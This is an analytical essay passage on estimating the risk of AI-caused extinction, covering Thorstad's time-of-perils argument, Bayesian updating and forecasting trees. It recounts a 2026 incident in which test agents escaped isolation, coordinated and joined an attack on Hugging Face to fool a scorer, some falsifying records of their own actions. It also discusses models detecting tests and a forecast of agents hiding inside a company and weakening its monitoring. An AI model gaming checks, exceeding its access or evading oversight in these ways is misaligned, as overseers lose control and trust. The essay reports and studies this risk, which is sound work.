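If people who survive this century face the same risk of extinction in every later century, halving this century's risk is worth exactly as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%. Halving a higher risk prevents more, but survivors can also expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel out. Removing a fixed number of percentage points is worth only a hundredth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 0.2%.

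If a billion people live in each century, as Bostrom assumes, and the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves an expected 50 lives. Bostrom's estimate is 100 million because he assumes that humanity, once saved, lasts for the full billion years. Thorstad also considers futures that become more valuable over time. Prevention is then worth more, but its value falls faster as risk rises than it would if each century were equally valuable.

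The main exception is what Thorstad calls the time of perils, a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. The table shows the benefit, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
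| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to devote a great deal to surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

He doubts that the danger to humanity will be brief. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will be even more powerful. He considers the hope that people will grow wiser, and an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety, but neither convinces him to expect the enormous fall in risk that the argument depends on.

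Thorstad leaves out the most important possibility here, that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by helping people manage every other risk. Some people who fear superintelligence also expect it to do this if it goes well. On their view, the danger is short and the reward for surviving it could be enormous. But to count that reward, they have to forecast thousands of years of safety as well as the risk from AI this century. Gowers's calculation doesn't depend on the longer forecast, since the eight million people it counts are already alive.

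## Whether the behaviour of today's AI systems can inform the estimate

Gowers and Thorstad both start their calculations from an assumed probability. If no observation could change that probability, the debate could fairly be called "idle speculation". When Good described the intelligence explosion in 1966, no machine could plan or conceal anything. Companies now run systems that do both, and researchers can study them. The Cosmos Institute calls such findings proximate estimates. Nobody has a tested way to turn them into a probability of extinction, but they may still show whether an estimate should go up or down.

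### How an observation changes an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so that 20% becomes 1 to 4:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if AI will cause extinction, divided by its probability if AI won't.

Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at 20%. Both think a leading AI company is 60% likely to catch one of its models sabotaging its work if AI is going to cause extinction, and 20% likely if it isn't. Catching a model would then have a likelihood ratio of 60% ÷ 20%, or 3, and finding nothing would have a ratio of 40% ÷ 80%, or 0.5.

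| | Starts at 1% | Starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds beforehand | 1 to 99 | 1 to 4 |
| The company finds sabotage (× 3) | 3 to 99, or about 3% | 3 to 4, or about 43% |
| The company finds none (× 0.5) | 1 to 198, or about 0.5% | 1 to 8, or about 11% |

If the company finds sabotage, both people triple their odds, and the gap between their estimates grows from 19 to 40 percentage points. They agree about what the discovery means and differ only in their starting estimates. Five unrelated discoveries of the same strength would bring them to 71% and 98%. Five reports about the same model would raise their estimates much less.

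If finding sabotage by AI systems would raise someone's estimate of the risk, finding none should lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. Someone who raises their estimate after every scandal but never lowers it after a quiet year isn't learning from the evidence.

However, Bayes' rule doesn't supply the likelihood ratio. People have to judge it themselves, and once they have heard the news they can easily choose a ratio that suits them, so it is better to ask them for it beforehand.

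### Choosing the observations in advance

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Each person gave a probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then named nearer-term events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. Each event forms a fork in a tree, with one branch if it happens and another if it doesn't, and later events fork from those branches. Every branch ends with a new probability of extinction.

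The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, and the researchers used those ratings, along with guesses about what experts would find informative, to choose most of the 13 questions on a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, while 11 experts who were worried about AI each answered a few. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%.

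A good question needs an answer that would change the estimate and a reasonable chance of getting that answer. McCaslin and colleagues combine the two by measuring how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. For a probability p, the uncertainty is:

H(p) = −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Uncertainty is zero when the probability is 0% or 100% and highest when it is 50%. In the sabotage example, learning the answer would remove about 12% of the uncertainty for the person who starts at 20% and about 7% for the person who starts at 1%. Few of the real questions reduced uncertainty by that much.

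| Event | Group | Chance it happens | Risk estimate if it does | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people, no human intended it, and the world's response is ineffective | Superforecasters | 6% | × 23 | 6.3% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people in a country out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Superforecasters | 16% | × 13 | 3.6% |
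| | Experts | 37% | × 1.9 | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | Superforecasters | 38% | × 2.4 | 1.6% |
| | Experts | 54% | × 1.4 | 3.0% |
| By 2070, nobody has built a general AI that experts consider aligned | Superforecasters | 34% | × 0.8 | 0.4% |
| | Experts | 46% | × 1.5 | 14.7% |

(The researchers didn't ask the experts about the first event.)

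These averages come from so few people that one person can dominate them. An event with a 16% chance can't raise anyone's estimate more than about sixfold without inconsistency, so the figure of 13 looks impossible. But it comes mostly from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise her estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Several others wouldn't change theirs at all.

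Experts considered the question about the last event the most informative on the list. Superforecasters would become slightly less worried if it happened, perhaps because they assumed that a world without aligned general AI would have no general AI at all. They cared more about concrete harm.

Seven superforecasters also gave forecasts for every combination of four events: the first three in the table, and experts concluding that somebody could cheaply make a pathogen capable of causing extinction. Their average estimate had by then risen to 0.94%, mainly because two of them had quadrupled theirs. If all four events happened, including a million deaths, they would multiply it by 10.7, to about 10%, which is still lower than the experts' initial estimate.

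The exercise was more successful at finding good questions. The superforecasters judged its questions about 2030 to be nine times as informative, on average, as the most popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Questions on those sites tend to be about AI's capabilities, such as whether it will pass a Turing test. Their answers are indirectly relevant to the risk because they show how fast AI is progressing, but they provide little evidence about how AI will behave.

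One of the top questions now seems to have an answer. The question was whether developers would disable a system that cost at least $5 million after it sought power in one of several ways, including hacking on its own initiative. In 2024, twelve forecasters put the chance at 70% on a public version of the question, Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*. On July 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated an unreleased model that had helped break into another company's computers. OpenAI didn't give the model's cost, but a leading company's most capable prototype would almost certainly have cost more than $5 million.

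### The break-in at Hugging Face

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. METR, a testing organisation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

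The investigators found that OpenAI's agents already had a way to work out the test's answers but believed that an automated scorer would disqualify them for cheating. Most of those that joined the attack were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly because of flaws in the test that nobody had noticed. OpenAI had first described its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal and thought they were after the answers.

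Some of this behaviour fits the classic argument about loss of control. Nobody told the agents to collect information, recruit help or hide evidence, but each was useful for passing the test. Some agents falsified records of their own actions. The investigators found examples in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small trials. Agents often joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assignment.

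Other parts fit the argument less well. On that argument, a system should try to stay switched on, but several agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the rest. This is not reassuring, because a group whose members make sacrifices for one another is harder to stop than a group whose members are selfish. But it suggests that people can't predict how AI systems will behave just by asking what would serve each system's own goal.

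Greenblatt (2026) writes in his own summary of the investigation that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". One agent concluded that the plan was malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the report.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was alarmed. Her *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists five things she had got wrong beforehand, including the scale of the attack and the agents' willingness to help one another. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She means that another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company, not that takeover has a 50% probability. She expects them to be capable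 of this by about the end of February 2027. The hidden group could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while staff handed over more of their work.

Her forecast has an early deadline, which makes it much easier to test than most forecasts about extinction. But if agents did what she predicts and did it well, people might not notice. Surprise alone also doesn't justify a large update, because a very unexpected observation can be about as likely whether or not AI is going to cause extinction.

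A sceptic can argue that OpenAI's test conditions produced the models' behaviour. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and turned off the usual safeguards to see the most they could do. It then gave impossible tasks to a prototype that its staff called "highly persistent". Readers of Cotra's essay asked why the models had any connection to the internet, and LeCun similarly blames leaky sandboxes. One reader suggested that "rogue agency" was the wrong description for systems that were simply trying very hard to complete a task.

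This last objection leaves much of the argument about loss of control intact, because that argument needs only a system that pursues some goal too hard, such as a high test score. The point about unusual conditions is stronger, but the behaviour wasn't confined to one week in July. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models also hacked real systems during testing.

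So people can reasonably assign the incident different likelihood ratios. If the person who began at 1% thinks it was only 1.2 times as likely in a world headed for extinction, she moves to 1.2%. The person who began at 20% moves to 43% if she thinks it was three times as likely. McCaslin and colleagues' participants had committed to their multipliers in advance. If the event in their question about disabling a power-seeking system has now happened, the average multipliers would move the superforecasters from 0.25% to about 0.6% and the experts from 17% to about 24%. The participants could fairly object that they had imagined a system seeking power for some purpose of its own, not one cheating in a test.

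Much therefore depends on why the agents behaved as they did. METR asks companies to log such incidents and to investigate what motives lay behind the worst of them and how training produced those motives (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The July investigation was a start, but OpenAI decided its scope and could remove unpublished information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and editing choices.

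OpenAI's response to the attack is also evidence. Some members of the 2026 expert panel expected small accidents to frighten people into adopting safeguards before a large one happened. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company paused parts of its development, the first time it had done so over safety. OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra. But it acknowledged that earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner, and by September 10 the Forecasting Research Institute was already asking GPT-6 Astra for forecasts. A company can evidently react to a warning, though in this case the warning was an attack large and clumsy enough to notice.

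### What AI systems can't yet do

The best evidence for reassurance is that present systems aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reviewed the research with guidance from more than 100 experts. Its senior advisers included Hinton and Narayanan, who are on opposite sides of this dispute.

AI's abilities have been described as "jagged". The best systems could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic mistakes during long tasks. Agents could reliably do some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. A system that fails to recover from a small error would struggle to carry out a plan against people trying to stop it.

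Worried readers will notice the trend instead. A year earlier, the limit had been less than ten minutes. By April 2026, on the measure Todd used, AI completed three-hour tasks 80% of the time, and in July the agents at OpenAI kept joint projects going for days by passing work to one another. AI did struggle with long tasks in February, but that was a poor guide to what it could do in July. Bengio and colleagues themselves thought that progress up to 2030 might stall, continue at the same speed or accelerate dramatically.

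According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It argued that the same assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope.

How much the safety of today's models should reassure us about later ones depends on why they are safe. A toddler won't crash the family car because he can't reach the pedals, but his parents can't infer from this how he will drive at 17. Similarly, if present models are safe only because they aren't capable enough to do much harm, that is a reason to lower an estimate of the risk over the next few months, but little reason to lower one for 2100. A finding that Anthropic's training reliably produced good intentions, or that its monitoring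 would catch a capable model that lacked them, would be much more relevant to later systems.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Researchers try to learn about a model's intentions by putting it in situations where it could misbehave and watching what it does. This works only if the model acts the same way when nobody is testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities might go undetected.

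Safety tests could be much less informative if models can recognise them, as an example using Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is badly misaligned. A well-aligned model would pass her test 95% of the time, and a misaligned model that did not recognise the test would pass 30% of the time. If the model passes, her estimate falls from 20% to about 7%. Now suppose that a misaligned model would recognise the test 90% of the time and, when it did, behave just as a well-aligned model would. It would then pass about 89% of the time, and a pass would lower her estimate only to about 19%.

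That is a bad case, and real models may not be like it. A model can treat a situation as a possible test and still behave as it would have anyway. It might also be just as likely to treat ordinary work as a possible test, in which case any good behaviour that depends on doing so would continue there. The danger comes from a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary work and behaves worse when it detects no test.

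Test awareness weakens the evidence from good results much more than the evidence from bad ones. If a model misbehaves while suspecting that it is being watched, the researcher has no reason to think it would do better unobserved. The agents at OpenAI cheated while believing that a scorer would read their transcripts. The evidence that remains useful despite test awareness is therefore mostly bad news, as people should expect. A researcher who ignored every pass and counted every failure in full would be alarmed by almost any model, including a safe one that sometimes made mistakes. To avoid this, she needs to estimate how often a safe model would fail the same test.

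### From present models to superintelligence

Critics can accept all this evidence and still deny that it has much to do with extinction. The agents in July were language models trying to raise a test score, and people found and stopped them. A superintelligence would by definition be far more capable, and it might be designed and trained differently.

People who worry about extinction can reply that the same gap undermines reassuring evidence. If a break-in by present models isn't evidence about superintelligence, then neither are years of helpful answers from chatbots, clean test results or LeCun's observation that present AI isn't clever enough to control humanity. A critic who rejects both kinds of evidence is left with her earlier estimate, and has to defend it with arguments such as Thorstad's.

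But the gap affects some kinds of evidence more than others. A model's goals, if it has any, could change completely with the next training method. Companies' behaviour probably changes more slowly. In July, a leading company failed to isolate systems that it knew were good at hacking, and missed early signs of trouble. More capable systems would be harder to contain, so this failure is more informative about the future than the agents' particular fixation on a scorer. Success at containing present systems would be less informative, because they might just not have been capable enough to escape.

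Critics can also argue that some of what seems alarming in present systems could disappear as they improve, just as their mistakes in counting objects might. A more capable model may understand its instructions better and make fewer of the blunders that look like bad intentions today.

Some participants in the forecasting exercises thought that the behaviour of AI systems could change their estimates. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the most informative questions for sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI, while those for the concerned group were mostly about alignment research. A sceptic who said in 2023 that such a demonstration would change her mind now has a possible example to consider, and can say whether it counts and how much her estimate has changed.
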